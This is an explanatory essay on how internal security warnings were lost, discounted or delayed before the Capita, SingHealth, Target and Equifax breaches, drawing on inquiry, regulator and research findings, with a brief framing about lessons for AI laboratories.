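# Ignored internal warnings in major cyber breaches, and what they imply for AI laboratories

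## Breach investigations and the path of an internal warning

In cybersecurity, an internal warning is a report by an organisation's own staff, auditors or hired testers that a weakness exists or that an attack may be under way. Investigators of large breaches often find that someone inside gave such a warning before the damage happened, and that nobody fixed the problem in time. A warning usually has to pass through several people before it reaches someone who can order a fix, and it can stop at any of them. AI laboratories have a similar problem, because the researcher or engineer who notices something wrong with a model or with the company's defences is rarely the person who can delay a release or pay for a repair. These laboratories can learn from breaches elsewhere because investigators have publicly examined a number of them using internal documents.

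The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *breach* as a loss of control over personal information, or any similar event in which an outsider gains or may have gained access to it or an insider uses it for an unauthorised purpose. *Data Breach*, from the engineering association IEEE, excludes attacks that knock a website offline unless data also gets out. IEEE's list of what attackers take includes intellectual property and login credentials as well as personal records.

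### Who investigates, and with what access

Most of what outsiders know about ignored warnings comes from post-mortems, which are published investigations of an incident. The warnings are recorded in e-mails, tickets and audit reports, so how much outsiders can learn about them from a post-mortem depends mainly on whether its writers could get those documents, and partly on what the writers wanted to show.

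Legislative committees can obtain large numbers of documents. The 2017 breach at Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, exposed data on 148 million people, and a committee of the House of Representatives spent 14 months investigating it. The committee's staff reviewed over 122,000 pages and held transcribed interviews with three former employees who had worked directly with IT, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). They also met with current and former Equifax employees and with Mandiant, the forensic firm that had examined the breach. But investigators can only read what a company has kept. A Senate inquiry into the same breach never saw some of the employees' chat messages because Equifax had not preserved them.

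Legislators gain from blaming a company, and from doing so in a way that supports the laws they want or spares them from passing any. Only the Republicans on the House Oversight Committee signed the House report. The committee's Democrats complained in *Top Dems Release New Staff Report on Equifax Breach* (2018) that the Republicans had left out their proposals and merely repeated the findings of journalists and government auditors. They published a rival report calling for a national notification law and stiffer civil penalties. The Democrats disagreed with the Republicans about what Congress should do but did not dispute the account of what had gone wrong inside Equifax, which is some reason to trust that account.

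A public inquiry can put more people under oath. In Singapore, an inquiry can summon witnesses, issue warrants to arrest those who stay away, and admit evidence that a court would refuse (Jayakumar, 2007, *Second reading speech on Inquiries Bill by DPM Prof S Jayakumar*). It cannot rule on civil or criminal liability, a limit the government wrote into the law to overcome witnesses' reluctance to testify, but it can find as a fact that someone's carelessness caused the harm. Singapore held such an inquiry in 2018, after hackers broke into the patient database of SingHealth, a public healthcare group. The committee heard 37 witnesses over 22 days and produced a public report of 454 pages (Koh, *Staff lapses and IT system vulnerabilities are key reasons behind SingHealth cyberattack*). A retired judge chaired it, and its members included the head of a cybersecurity company (MDDI, 2019, *Public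 Report of the COI into the cyber attack on Singapore Health*). The weakness of these inquiries is that a minister picks the members, and may do so even when the inquiry concerns a body for which that minister is responsible.

The United States took a gentler approach with the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that people compared to the board that investigates air crashes. The panel could not compel anyone to take part, so the nearly 80 organisations and individuals it interviewed about Log4j, a flaw in a very widely used piece of software, all did so voluntarily (IT Brew's *IT pros consider immediate consequences of a halted CSRB* (2025)). A board that depends on voluntary cooperation presumably has some reason to avoid antagonising its witnesses. It was also easy to abolish, and the Trump administration disbanded it in early 2025, partway through an investigation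 of the Salt Typhoon hack of telecommunications providers (Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*).

Regulators work mostly through written questions, and their reports can be the best source for following a single warning. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated a 2023 attack on Capita, an outsourcing company, in which hackers stole data on 6.6 million people. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) cites Capita's answers and internal documents point by point, including three reports by hired testers. The record has gaps, because Capita did not supply the latest internal security audits of the affected business units when the ICO asked for them. A regulator that intends to impose a fine also has to show fault, while the company wants to keep the fine small. The ICO first proposed £45 million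 and settled for £14 million after Capita admitted liability and gave up its right to appeal, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). As a result, no tribunal has tested the ICO's account.

In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyers can request the documents themselves. Breach suits in the US have multiplied since 2020. *Privilege Under Pressure*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarised by the blogger Dissent (2025), suggests this may be because California's privacy law lets victims claim $100 to $750 each. Companies try to keep forensic reports out of these cases by claiming legal privilege, which keeps a client's dealings with a lawyer confidential, but federal courts narrowed that protection in a series of decisions from 2020 to 2023 (Dissent, 2025). Documents from before a breach have hardly any protection. When the health insurer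 Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold its technology audits from 2013 and 2014, the court called them normal business functions and refused.

A written internal warning can be useful evidence for a plaintiff, which worries the people who write such warnings. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for security. Industry leaders feared that the SEC's approach would turn honest risk assessments into weapons and discourage CISOs from recording weaknesses at all, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. A judge threw out most of the allegations in July 2024 (Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025)),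 and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 (the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025)), but the fear may well persist.

The breached company can see the most about a breach but has the best reasons to write little of it down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. None of the 23 breach lawyers always encouraged the forensic firm to write a final report, and about half routinely told it not to. One investigator guessed that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One described the fear that the experts would list nine repairs, the client would make three, and the next intruder would come in through one of the other six. Several lawyers also said that part of their job before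 any breach was to prevent audits that showed a client's security in a bad light, so even the original warning can be softened. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews like these cannot show how common a practice is, but the lawyers' motive is clear.

Journalists cannot compel anyone to talk or hand over documents, so they depend on staff, former staff and leaked papers. A person who left on bad terms will often talk more readily than the manager who made the decision. Journalists also have a reason to emphasize ignored warnings, which make good stories. Like all investigators, they know how things ended, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known.

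### Four kinds of warning

An alert is an automatic notice from a security tool that something may be wrong. In a large organisation, alerts go to a security operations centre, where analysts first triage them, or sort them by urgency. Alerts lose their value within hours. Capita's software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes of the first intrusion, on 22 March 2023, after an employee had unknowingly downloaded a malicious file. The company aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but it took 58 hours to isolate the machine. By then the attacker had gained access elsewhere in the network, and about a week after the first intrusion nearly a terabyte of data was stolen. The ICO compared Capita's one-hour target with those of 16 other providers and found an average of just over an hour, so Capita had missed an ordinary standard. Its security team had too few analysts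 and had been missing the target for at least six months.

A reported weakness is a flaw that a member of staff has spotted and that nobody has exploited yet, as far as anyone knows, such as a server that lacks an update or a password that too many people share. The fix can safely wait a few days, and partly for that reason it tends to be put off for months.

Some internal warnings come from auditors, who compare what an organisation does with a standard, or from penetration testers, who try to break into its systems with permission. Both report their findings in writing, with a grade and a recommendation, so the organisation cannot easily claim later that nobody knew. By August 2022 at the latest, testers had told Capita that its domain administrators, whose accounts control a whole network, could log on to ordinary servers. Logging on leaves a scrambled copy of the password in the server's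 memory, which an intruder who took over that server could use to take over the rest of the network. The testers recommended that administrators use a separate, weaker account for everyday servers. Reports on different business units graded the risk high in January 2023 and medium in February. One unit fixed the problem on 22 March, the day the attacker got in, but another had still not fixed it. Capita later confirmed that the attacker had harvested login details by a method similar to the one in the test reports.

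A staff member's objection to a decision, unlike an alert from a security tool, does not point to a defect that everyone would recognise. An engineer might say that the company should not launch on Monday, or should not give a supplier so much access. There is often no form for raising such an objection, and the person who hears it may have made the decision, for reasons that seemed reasonable at the time. An investigator can measure to the minute how long an alert went unanswered, but has to judge whether an overruled objection deserved a better answer.

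### From noticing to fixing

A warning has to get through six steps to be effective. Suppose Mira, an engineer at a company that sells concert tickets, discovers that an old server full of customer records still accepts a password known to a former contractor. Her warning could fail at any of these steps.

1. Someone notices the problem. The company's scanner checks only the machines on its equipment list, and the old server is not on it. If Mira's own work had never taken her there, there would be no warning.
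2. She reports it. She might only grumble to a colleague over lunch, or keep quiet because the last person to raise such a thing spent a weekend fixing it.
3. The report reaches an accountable owner, the named person who must fix a problem or answer for leaving it. Mira's ticket goes to the infrastructure team, which forwards it to marketing, which set the server up years ago and thinks infrastructure runs it. What the ticket needs now is escalation: someone has to pass the concern to a person with more authority to act on it. If nobody does, it goes back and forth until somebody closes it as a duplicate.
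4. The owner decides. One proper answer is remediation, the work of fixing a reported weakness. Another is risk acceptance, a recorded decision to leave a known weakness unfixed, with a named decider. The head of marketing chooses neither, says "after the summer sale", and sets no date.
5. Someone makes the fix and checks it. A technician changes the password on the server and closes the ticket, but forgets the backup copy, which still takes the old one. Nobody tries the old password again.
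6. Executives learn what remains open. The CISO's quarterly slide shows 96% of tickets closed, Mira's among them. The chief executive would have paid to replace the server, and never hears of it.

Every large organisation lives with some known flaws, because repairs cost money and interrupt services, so leaving a weakness open is not in itself a failure. The ICO accepted that proper controls on administrator accounts would have been complex and possibly expensive for a network of Capita's size, but it thought a company with Capita's resources should have paid for them. Risk acceptance adds a signature from someone who knew the facts and had the authority to decide. That person is often not the CISO, who in many companies can advise, keep the list of known weaknesses and chase other departments for repairs, but cannot order them to switch off a system that earns money.

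### Discounted, routed around or lost

The word "ignored" covers three separate failures. Decision-makers discount a warning when they receive it and have the authority to act but give it too little weight, as the head of marketing did with Mira's. People route around a warning when they arrange for a decision to be made without considering it or without consulting whoever would press it. For example, marketing would be routing around a warning if the ticket company required the CISO's signature on any system holding customer data and marketing registered the server as a "test system" to avoid asking. An organisation loses a warning when the warning never reaches anyone who could decide, as when the ticket is passed back and forth between two teams.

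The fixes also differ. A better ticketing system may keep warnings from getting lost, but it does little about a manager who reads a warning and dismisses it. When people route around a warning, the organization needs a rule about who must sign off and someone to check that people follow it.

Investigators cannot always tell whether a company lost a warning or discounted it. Capita's written standard required every penetration test report to go to the CISO's security office, which was supposed to record the weaknesses and track the repairs. Yet Capita told the ICO that the business units managed their own tests, and that its federated structure made an overall analysis of them impossible. The reports may have stayed in the units, so that nobody with authority over the whole network had the warning, or they may have reached the security office, and someone there or further up discounted it.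 The ICO concluded that senior security staff were probably aware of the weakness, or should have been, and that Capita "either failed to address it, or assumed the risk for it". That was enough to justify a fine, but it does not establish who, if anyone, decided to accept the risk.

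## Warnings that never leave the technical team

It is unclear how far up Capita's management the testers' reports went. The inquiry into the 2018 attack on SingHealth had better evidence on this point because it could question staff under oath about their own chat messages. It found that staff saw signs of the attack for four weeks before any senior manager heard about it. During those weeks, hackers copied the records of about 1.5 million patients.

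### Four weeks at SingHealth

Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), the IT agency for Singapore's public healthcare sector, ran SingHealth's computer systems. SingHealth relied on IHiS so heavily that its own managers had no independent view of the security risks, according to the minister's statement to parliament in MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019). Nearly everyone who handled the warning therefore worked for IHiS. IT administrators looked after the servers and databases, and a security incident response manager dealt with suspected attacks. A cluster information security officer oversaw security for SingHealth's group of institutions and was responsible for deciding whether to alert senior management.

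The attack began on 23 August 2017, according to the committee's report as quoted in *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019). The hackers spent about ten months working their way towards the database of electronic medical records. They mainly wanted the personal and medication data of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. The committee described the attacker as "stealthy but not silent", as quoted in *Probe report on SingHealth data breach points to basic failings* (Tham, 2019).

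On 11 June 2018 administrators noticed failed attempts to get into the database, which continued over the next two weeks. The administrators looked into them and told the security team, which did not treat them as an incident. On 27 June the hackers got in and began copying records. They continued until 4 July, when an administrator spotted odd queries and colleagues shut them down. By then the hackers had the personal details of 1.5 million people and the prescription records of 160,000 of them, including the prime minister.

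The same day, Benjamin Lee, a system engineer, posted a message in a group chat that included the incident response manager. "We really need to escalate into incident", he wrote, adding that someone seemed to have got into the database and that the attack was still going on. Mothership's *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (2018) recounts that the people in the chat already knew of attempts to access 100,000 patient records. The manager did not reply immediately. On 6 July he wrote: "Once we escalate to management, there will be no day, no night."

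IHiS's senior management finally heard about the attack on the night of 9 July. On 10 July they told the government's Cyber Security Agency, the health ministry and SingHealth. The hackers came back on 19 July through another foothold in the network, but by then investigators were at work.

The executives reported the matter to the authorities within about a day of hearing of it, which is good evidence that the warning had been held up below them. The incident response manager had received it but put off passing it on, partly because he feared extra pressure on himself and his team.

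### Why nobody told the executives

The manager gave the inquiry several reasons for waiting. He expected senior managers to chase him for updates and wanted more information to give them first. His mother went into hospital on 6 July, which added to the strain. The committee also saw signs of worry that a false alarm would look bad to the organisation. He misunderstood what a "security incident" was and when to report one. PortSwigger's *Inadequate staff training and cyber defenses were main cause of disastrous leak* quotes a passage of the report saying that the cluster information security officer shared that misunderstanding.

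One of the committee's recommendations suggests that staff thought they only had to report successful attacks. The committee wanted response plans to state clearly, with examples, that an attempt to compromise a system is itself a reportable incident. Someone who waits for proof that an attempt has succeeded will often report it after the attacker has started taking data.

Bruce Liang, the chief executive of IHiS, told the inquiry that there was "an art involved" in reporting attacks, with a fair bit of intuition and judgement (The Online Citizen, 2018). He also argued that the repeated login attempts "should have been classified as a security incident before June 26". These views are hard to reconcile. If reporting depends on judgement, a manager who fears the consequences can always decide that it is too early to report. A written rule gives him less room to do so, and it protects him if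 the alarm turns out to be false, because he can show that he followed it.

The cluster information security officer could have corrected the manager's mistake. He learnt of the suspicious activity in June, but Tham reported that the officer took no steps to understand it and left the decision about escalation to the manager. The committee accused him of "an alarming lack of concern", since by 4 July it was clear that someone might have breached a critical system. Two people at IHiS could send a warning upwards, but because the officer relied on the manager, escalation in practice depended on the manager alone.

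The administrators did better, and the committee praised several junior staff for spotting and following up the activity, although it found that they could not tell that a sophisticated attack was under way. They had no procedure for reporting incidents and did not know the security policies well. They naturally told the security team, but everything then depended on that team. On 4 July, Lee saw that the matter had to go higher, but he could only urge his seniors to escalate it. A direct line to an executive might have saved five days, if he had known about it and felt free to use it.

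IHiS had also left an older warning unresolved, although nobody had kept it quiet. In early 2017 testers had found weaknesses in the network and reported them through the proper channel. IHiS had more than a year to fix them, but some were still there when the attack came. The committee thought the attacker may have exploited them, according to OpenGov Asia. It also criticised an open connection between servers at Singapore General Hospital and the medical records database. IHiS had set up that link temporarily, to move data to a new system, and had never closed it.

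In January 2019 IHiS dismissed two employees, the incident response manager and the head of the team that ran the compromised servers. It demoted the cluster information security officer and moved him to another job. It fined five senior managers, including Liang, and fined two middle managers less. Three staff received letters of commendation. Singapore's data protection regulator separately fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000, its highest penalties at the time. In its *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019), the Ministry of Health then promised clearer reporting channels and criteria for escalation.

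There is a case for fining executives over a warning that never reached them. The committee wrote that the way staff and middle managers treat security incidents is "very much shaped by organisational culture", and executives have more influence over that culture than anyone else. A commentator at RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, went further in *SingHealth Cyber Attack* (2019), describing a "culture of complacency" at both organisations. That description fits the cluster information security officer well, but it doesn't fit the engineer who was asking his seniors to escalate, and it only partly fits a manager who foresaw exactly how much trouble the incident would cause.

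### Target's unanswered alerts

The American retailer Target also received warnings before its data breach in late 2013, but they came from software. Thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and the personal data of up to 70 million customers, with at least 12 million people in both groups. Most of what is publicly known about the warnings comes from journalists. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), written by the Democratic chairman's staff, drew on press reports and outside experts and was finished before Target had completed its own forensic examination.

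On their account, the intruders entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, using a login stolen from a small refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of the company's tills with software that copied card details. That day they also installed a program on a Target server to send the stolen data out, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Target's FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert at each installation. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November.

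Target had about two days to prevent the theft between the first FireEye alerts and 2 December, when the data began to leave. FireEye's software could have deleted the malicious program automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. The software had also identified the addresses of the outside servers that would receive the data. Target learnt of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department called.

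*Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Michael Riley and colleagues, Bloomberg Businessweek, 2014) reported that monitoring staff in Bangalore noticed the alerts and told the security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The Senate staff used this article for their account of the alerts but left out the part about Bangalore, so the journalists' sources are the only basis for the claim that the alerts were passed on. If they were, a person had already judged them worth reporting, and the failure lay with whoever received them in Minneapolis.

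John Mulligan, Target's finance chief, gave the company's reply in his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (2014). He said that Target's systems logged more than a billion activities a day, and that software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the security operations centre, whose staff opened dozens of cases daily. He acknowledged that some of the intruders' activity had reached the centre and that security professionals had evaluated it. He said Target was asking whether "different judgments may have led to different outcomes".

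By Target's account, its analysts saw the activity and made a judgement call. The Senate staff suggested that a competent analyst might have mistaken the alert for a false positive, because it had the generic name "malware.binary" and the system could have been raising alarms often. Target has an obvious interest in describing a failure as a judgement call, but admitting that its analysts had seen the activity did not help its case either. Its account and the journalists' can both be true if the analysts in Minneapolis looked at the alerts briefly and moved on.

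At the hearing itself, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), Mulligan was more guarded. He agreed that the contractor's poor security had played a part. When the chairman asked him to acknowledge that Target had failed to monitor its network properly, he replied that the company had separated the parts of its network as required and had passed an industry security assessment two months before the attack. He did not answer the question about monitoring. He also said he did not know how the intruders had got from the edge of the network to the tills.

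The "kill chain" in the Senate staff's title is a way of analysing attacks that researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011. It divides an attack into steps, such as delivering the malicious software and sending out the data. The attacker has to complete every step, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. An internal warning can be stopped in the same way, by a single analyst who dismisses it.

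According to a Wall Street Journal report that Senate staff cited, Target's security staff had also raised misgivings about weaknesses in the payment system before the attack. The Senate staff could not establish whether Target had done anything in response.

### Research on keeping quiet

In their 1970 paper *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect, people's tendency to withhold or soften bad news. In their experiment, participants learnt that another participant, who was about to arrive, should phone home about either good or bad news. They were more willing to tell him which kind of news it was when it was good. They had not caused the bad news and the recipient had no power over them, so people can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they have little to lose.

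At work, having a boss gives people other reasons to stay silent. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a theory of these reasons in *Organizational Silence* (2000), without collecting data of their own. They argued that many senior managers fear negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. In their theory, such managers tend to centralise decisions and set up few channels for feedback from below. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and most eventually stop doing it.

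Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a troublemaker or complainer, which could damage relationships they valued. Some thought speaking up would change nothing, and some feared retaliation. Because the 85% includes anyone who had ever kept quiet about something important, it doesn't show how many concerns go unreported, and 40 interviews are too few to generalise from with much confidence.

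James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked at beliefs that people carry from one job to the next. For *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) they ran four studies, the first of which drew on interviews with 190 people at a high-technology company. They identified five common beliefs about speaking up:

- A boss will take criticism of a project or procedure personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
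- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

In later surveys of other working adults, people who held these beliefs more strongly also reported more silence, even after Detert and Edmondson allowed for personal and workplace factors that earlier research had linked to it. The surveys relied on people's own accounts and could not show that the beliefs caused the silence. They suggest that a friendly manager may not be enough to get staff to speak up, because staff can bring the habit of silence with them.

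### Which findings fit SingHealth

The belief about solid data fits best, because the incident response manager wanted more information before he told senior managers anything. He expected them to ask for it. Waiting for details is sensible for most business problems, but it can be disastrous during an attack, when the details take days to establish and the executives could be calling in help meanwhile. The worry about a false alarm resembles the fear of looking bad that Milliken and her colleagues heard about most often.

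His best-documented fear fits less well. "No day, no night" is a complaint about workload. He did not expect his bosses to punish or ignore him, and if anything he expected them to pay too much attention. Research on silence has concentrated on people's standing and relationships at work, but in an emergency the person who reports a problem often has to spend the following nights dealing with it. Even if an organisation reassures staff that nobody will blame them for a false alarm, they still have this reason to delay unless it also sends more people to help.

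Morrison and Milliken's theory is harder to test here. The lack of a reporting procedure for administrators looks like the missing feedback channels they described. But they traced such gaps to managers who do not want to hear bad news, and an organisation can also lack a procedure because nobody thought to write one. IHiS's executives acted quickly in July, which is some evidence that they were willing to hear bad news.

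Lee's conduct is the clearest exception to the research. He bluntly delivered bad news to someone senior to him in front of colleagues. As Detert and Edmondson would predict, he did not go over that person's head. But he and his colleagues did not know the escalation rules well, so he may not have known where else to go.

### Fear or failure to recognise the danger

Training can help people recognise an attack. It may do little for someone who recognises one but is afraid to report it, and could even make matters worse if it teaches a manager how much work a real incident brings.

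The dates roughly separate failure to recognise the danger from reluctance to report it. From 11 to 26 June, staff could see repeated failed logins but no theft. The administrators, who had already spoken up and had no obvious reason to hide anything, did not understand what the logins meant. Neither did the cluster information security officer, whose inaction the committee blamed on lack of concern and a mistaken idea of what an incident was. So failure to recognise the danger probably explains most of the delay in June. That explanation is much weaker after 4 July, when Lee wrote plainly in a message that an attack was under way. The manager's reply two days later was about the consequences of reporting it.

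The theft ended on 4 July, so the fear that the manager put in writing on 6 July could not have caused the loss of the records. It did keep the executives uninformed for a few more days, while the hackers still had footholds in the network. The delay in June was the damaging one. Popular accounts of the breach give the opposite impression. HCAMag's *SingHealth cyber-attack inquiry*, for example, presents it as the story of a manager who ignored warnings because he did not want more work.

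This separation is imperfect. The manager's testimony suggests that he also dreaded management's questions before 4 July, and someone who dreads reporting has a reason to prefer a narrow definition of what he must report, though he may not notice that he is doing so. It is also easier to tell an inquiry that you misunderstood a definition than that you put off an unpleasant task, so his claim of confusion deserves less trust than his chat message, which he wrote before he knew that anyone would investigate. But the officer held the same mistaken idea, so the manager probably did not invent it as an excuse.

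The committee believed that with proper training IHiS's staff could have stopped the attackers and averted the breach. This is plausible for June, because a manager who knew that attempted break-ins were reportable would have had two weeks to act before the attackers took the first record. It is less convincing for July, when an engineer without that training recognised the attack and his manager still waited.

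There is little sign that fear kept Target's analysts quiet. Neither the Senate staff nor Mulligan suggested it, and if Riley and colleagues were right about Bangalore, at least some staff did pass the alerts on. More likely, people who looked at hundreds of events a day misjudged a few of them. Research on employee silence explains little about such mistakes because it focuses on people who already believe something is wrong.

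## Warnings that reach nobody responsible for the fix

At Equifax in 2017, the security team forwarded a warning about faulty software to more than 400 people within a day, but not to the developer who knew the company used it. Hackers later broke in through that software and stole data on 56% of American adults, by the House Oversight Committee's count. Unlike the SingHealth manager who held back a warning, Equifax's security staff passed theirs on, but they had no way to make anyone respond.

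The fullest accounts are the House report and a bipartisan 2019 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*. They agree on the main events.

### An email to 400 people

On 7 March 2017 the volunteers who maintain Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, announced a serious flaw in it and released a patch. Until a website's operator installed the patch, anyone could make the site's server run commands by sending it a specially written request. On 8 March US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, sent Equifax a notice about the flaw.

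On 9 March Equifax's threat and vulnerability team emailed the notice to its mailing list of more than 400 staff. The team told anyone responsible for a system that used Struts to install the patch within 48 hours, the deadline company policy set for critical flaws.

Each recipient then had to work out whether the order applied to them. Senate staff found that the developer who knew about the company's use of Struts was not on the mailing list. The developer's manager was on it but did not forward the email to anyone on the team. Equifax officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, that the list was out of date.

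Nobody had to reply, either. When the 48 hours were up, the security team could not tell whether a silent recipient had installed the patch, had no Struts to patch, thought a colleague was dealing with it, or had never opened the email.

A 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané suggests why some recipients might have left it to others. Students overheard what sounded like a fellow student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. This can be only part of the explanation at Equifax. Many of the 400 recipients had no systems that used Struts and were right not to act, and the person who most needed the email never got it.

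On 15 March, Equifax's security team scanned the company's public-facing systems for vulnerable copies of Struts and found none. The Federal Trade Commission, which later sued Equifax, alleged that staff had not set up the scanner to search all of the company's public websites correctly. The clean result may have been worse than no scan, because it gave the team a reason to stop looking. The flaw also came up on 16 March at a monthly meeting about current threats, but Senate staff found that senior managers did not routinely attend these meetings and that there was little follow-up.

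The scan had missed the portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. The portal ran on a system from the 1970s. Mandiant, the forensic firm, found signs that someone had tried out the flaw there on 10 March, before the 48-hour deadline had passed. Even a patch installed at the deadline would have come too late to stop that attempt. The theft began on 13 May, nine weeks after the deadline, when attackers used the same flaw to install tools for controlling the server remotely.

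The attack lasted 76 days. The intruders found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them into 48 databases unrelated to the dispute portal, and they ran about 9,000 queries. Equifax had a device for inspecting traffic to and from the portal, but it could not read encrypted traffic because its digital certificate had expired. Staff installed a new certificate on 29 July and noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately.

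The House Oversight Committee found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains. Each certificate includes its expiry date, so someone has to be responsible for renewing it, but nobody has to discover the problem or warn anyone about it. Given how many expired, it seems likely that many had nobody clearly responsible for renewing them.

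### The 2015 audit

Two years before the breach, Equifax's internal auditors examined how the company installed patches and counted more than 8,500 known weaknesses that staff had failed to patch on time. More than 1,000 of these were rated critical, high or medium risk and were on systems reachable from outside the company's network. The House staff, quoted in Carrier Management (2018), wrote that the audit had found "a number of significant deficiencies within the patching process".

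The high count is hard to interpret without knowing how the auditors arrived at it. A single missing update on 500 machines may count 500 times, and every large company has some backlog. The auditors' findings about the process are more useful. They said Equifax ran patching on an "honor system", meaning it told people to install patches and trusted that they had. They also found that Equifax had no complete inventory of its hardware and software.

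Without an inventory, the security team had to send the email of 9 March to everybody and hope that those affected would realise it applied to them. A list of systems, the software each one used and the person in charge of it would have let the team look up Struts and write to a handful of people by name. The missing inventory also limited the scan, because a scanner can only check the locations it is given.

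Such a list was hard to compile because Equifax had grown partly by buying other companies and had built many of its older systems itself. According to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018), the House committee concluded that Equifax had not modernised its security to keep pace with its aggressive growth and data gathering.

Equifax did not carry out a follow-up audit before the breach, and Senate staff found that it had left several of the auditors' findings unaddressed. It may have made some progress on the others. But a second audit would have had to check whether anyone confirmed that patches were in place, and the events of March 2017 suggest that still nobody did.

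Equifax's two main competitors, Experian and TransUnion, faced the same flaw in the same month. Senate staff found that both companies kept an inventory of their systems, scanned more often than Equifax did and used software to verify that patches were installed. Neither suffered a comparable breach through Struts. Two companies are a small sample, and attackers may not have tried as hard to breach them. But they were in the same business and held similar data, so Equifax could almost certainly have taken the same precautions.

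### Security and IT under different executives

Equifax's chief security officer, Susan Mauldin, reported to the chief legal officer. The IT department, which had to install the patches, reported to the chief information officer, David Webb. House staff learnt that the company had moved security out of IT years earlier, after the two departments' heads at the time fell out over strategy, and their successors inherited the arrangement.

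Mauldin's team could therefore tell IT to install a patch within 48 hours, but it could not make IT do so. If IT didn't respond, she could complain to the chief legal officer, who could raise the matter with Webb. The first person with authority over both departments was the chief executive, Richard Smith, and Mauldin was not part of the senior leadership team that met with him. Webb described patching as a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him, according to the Senate report. This was a fair description of who installs software, but it also meant that the executive in charge of IT did not regard checking the work as his concern.

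The House Oversight Committee considered the lack of clear lines of authority a main cause of the breach. It described an "execution gap" between those who developed IT policy and those who carried it out. The patching policy assigned duties to the "owners" of each system and application, but the testimony House staff collected left it unclear who held those roles for the dispute portal.

The committee was probably right that the split made things worse, but it is easy to overstate how much. If Mauldin had reported to Webb, the mailing list would still have been out of date and the scanner would still have missed the portal. The security team heard nothing back from IT about the patch, and then its scan found no problem. A shared boss would have helped most if IT had refused to patch. Someone responsible for both teams might still have noticed earlier that security was issuing orders without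 learning whether IT had followed them. But that depends on the boss, and Webb doesn't seem to have taken much interest in patching.

Putting security under IT has its own drawback, because a chief information officer who has to keep systems running and projects on schedule may not want to hear from a subordinate that a system should come offline. Companies that keep the two apart often do so for this reason, so Equifax's structure was defensible in principle. But security needed a routine way to see what IT had done, and Equifax relied on the honour system instead.

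### The employee who did not forward the email

Smith resigned in September 2017 and testified before Congress a week later. He attributed the breach largely to an unnamed employee who had failed to forward the email ordering the patch. The House report identified the employee as Graeme Payne, a senior vice president and the chief information officer for the company's global corporate platforms. Equifax had dismissed Payne the day before Smith testified.

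Payne told House investigators that Smith's testimony was a "gross simplification", Carrier Management reported. He was one of more than 400 people who were sent the email, and he said nobody had ever told him to forward it. He said the idea that a senior vice president should forward every such notice to people three or four layers below him "just doesn't hold water", and that a company that had to rely on such a process had a problem.

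Payne had an interest in saying so, and the case against him has some merit. His group supported the dispute portal, and a manager who receives an order with a 48-hour deadline might reasonably ask his staff whether it affects them, even if nobody has told him to.

But the rest of the evidence supports Payne. The auditors had described the honour system two years earlier, when nobody had any reason to protect him. According to the Senate report, the person who didn't forward the email was the developer's own manager, who was presumably junior to Payne, since Payne said he was far removed from the people who did the patching. If at least two people could each have prevented the breach by forwarding an email, and neither had a clear duty to do so, then dismissing one of them would have left the next warning just as likely to get lost. Smith's account also leaves out the scan, the certificate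 and the file of passwords, although he acknowledged elsewhere in his testimony that the scan had failed.

Equifax disputed the House report when it came out in December 2018. It complained that the committee had given it only a few hours to review about 100 pages, and said it had still found significant inaccuracies. The company objected in general terms and said it supported many of the recommendations.

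The official accounts differ in places. The House committee found that the certificate had lapsed for 19 months, for example, while the GAO wrote that it had expired about ten months before the breach. But Smith himself told Congress about the 9 March email, the 48-hour deadline and the scan that found nothing, so those details are unlikely to be wrong.

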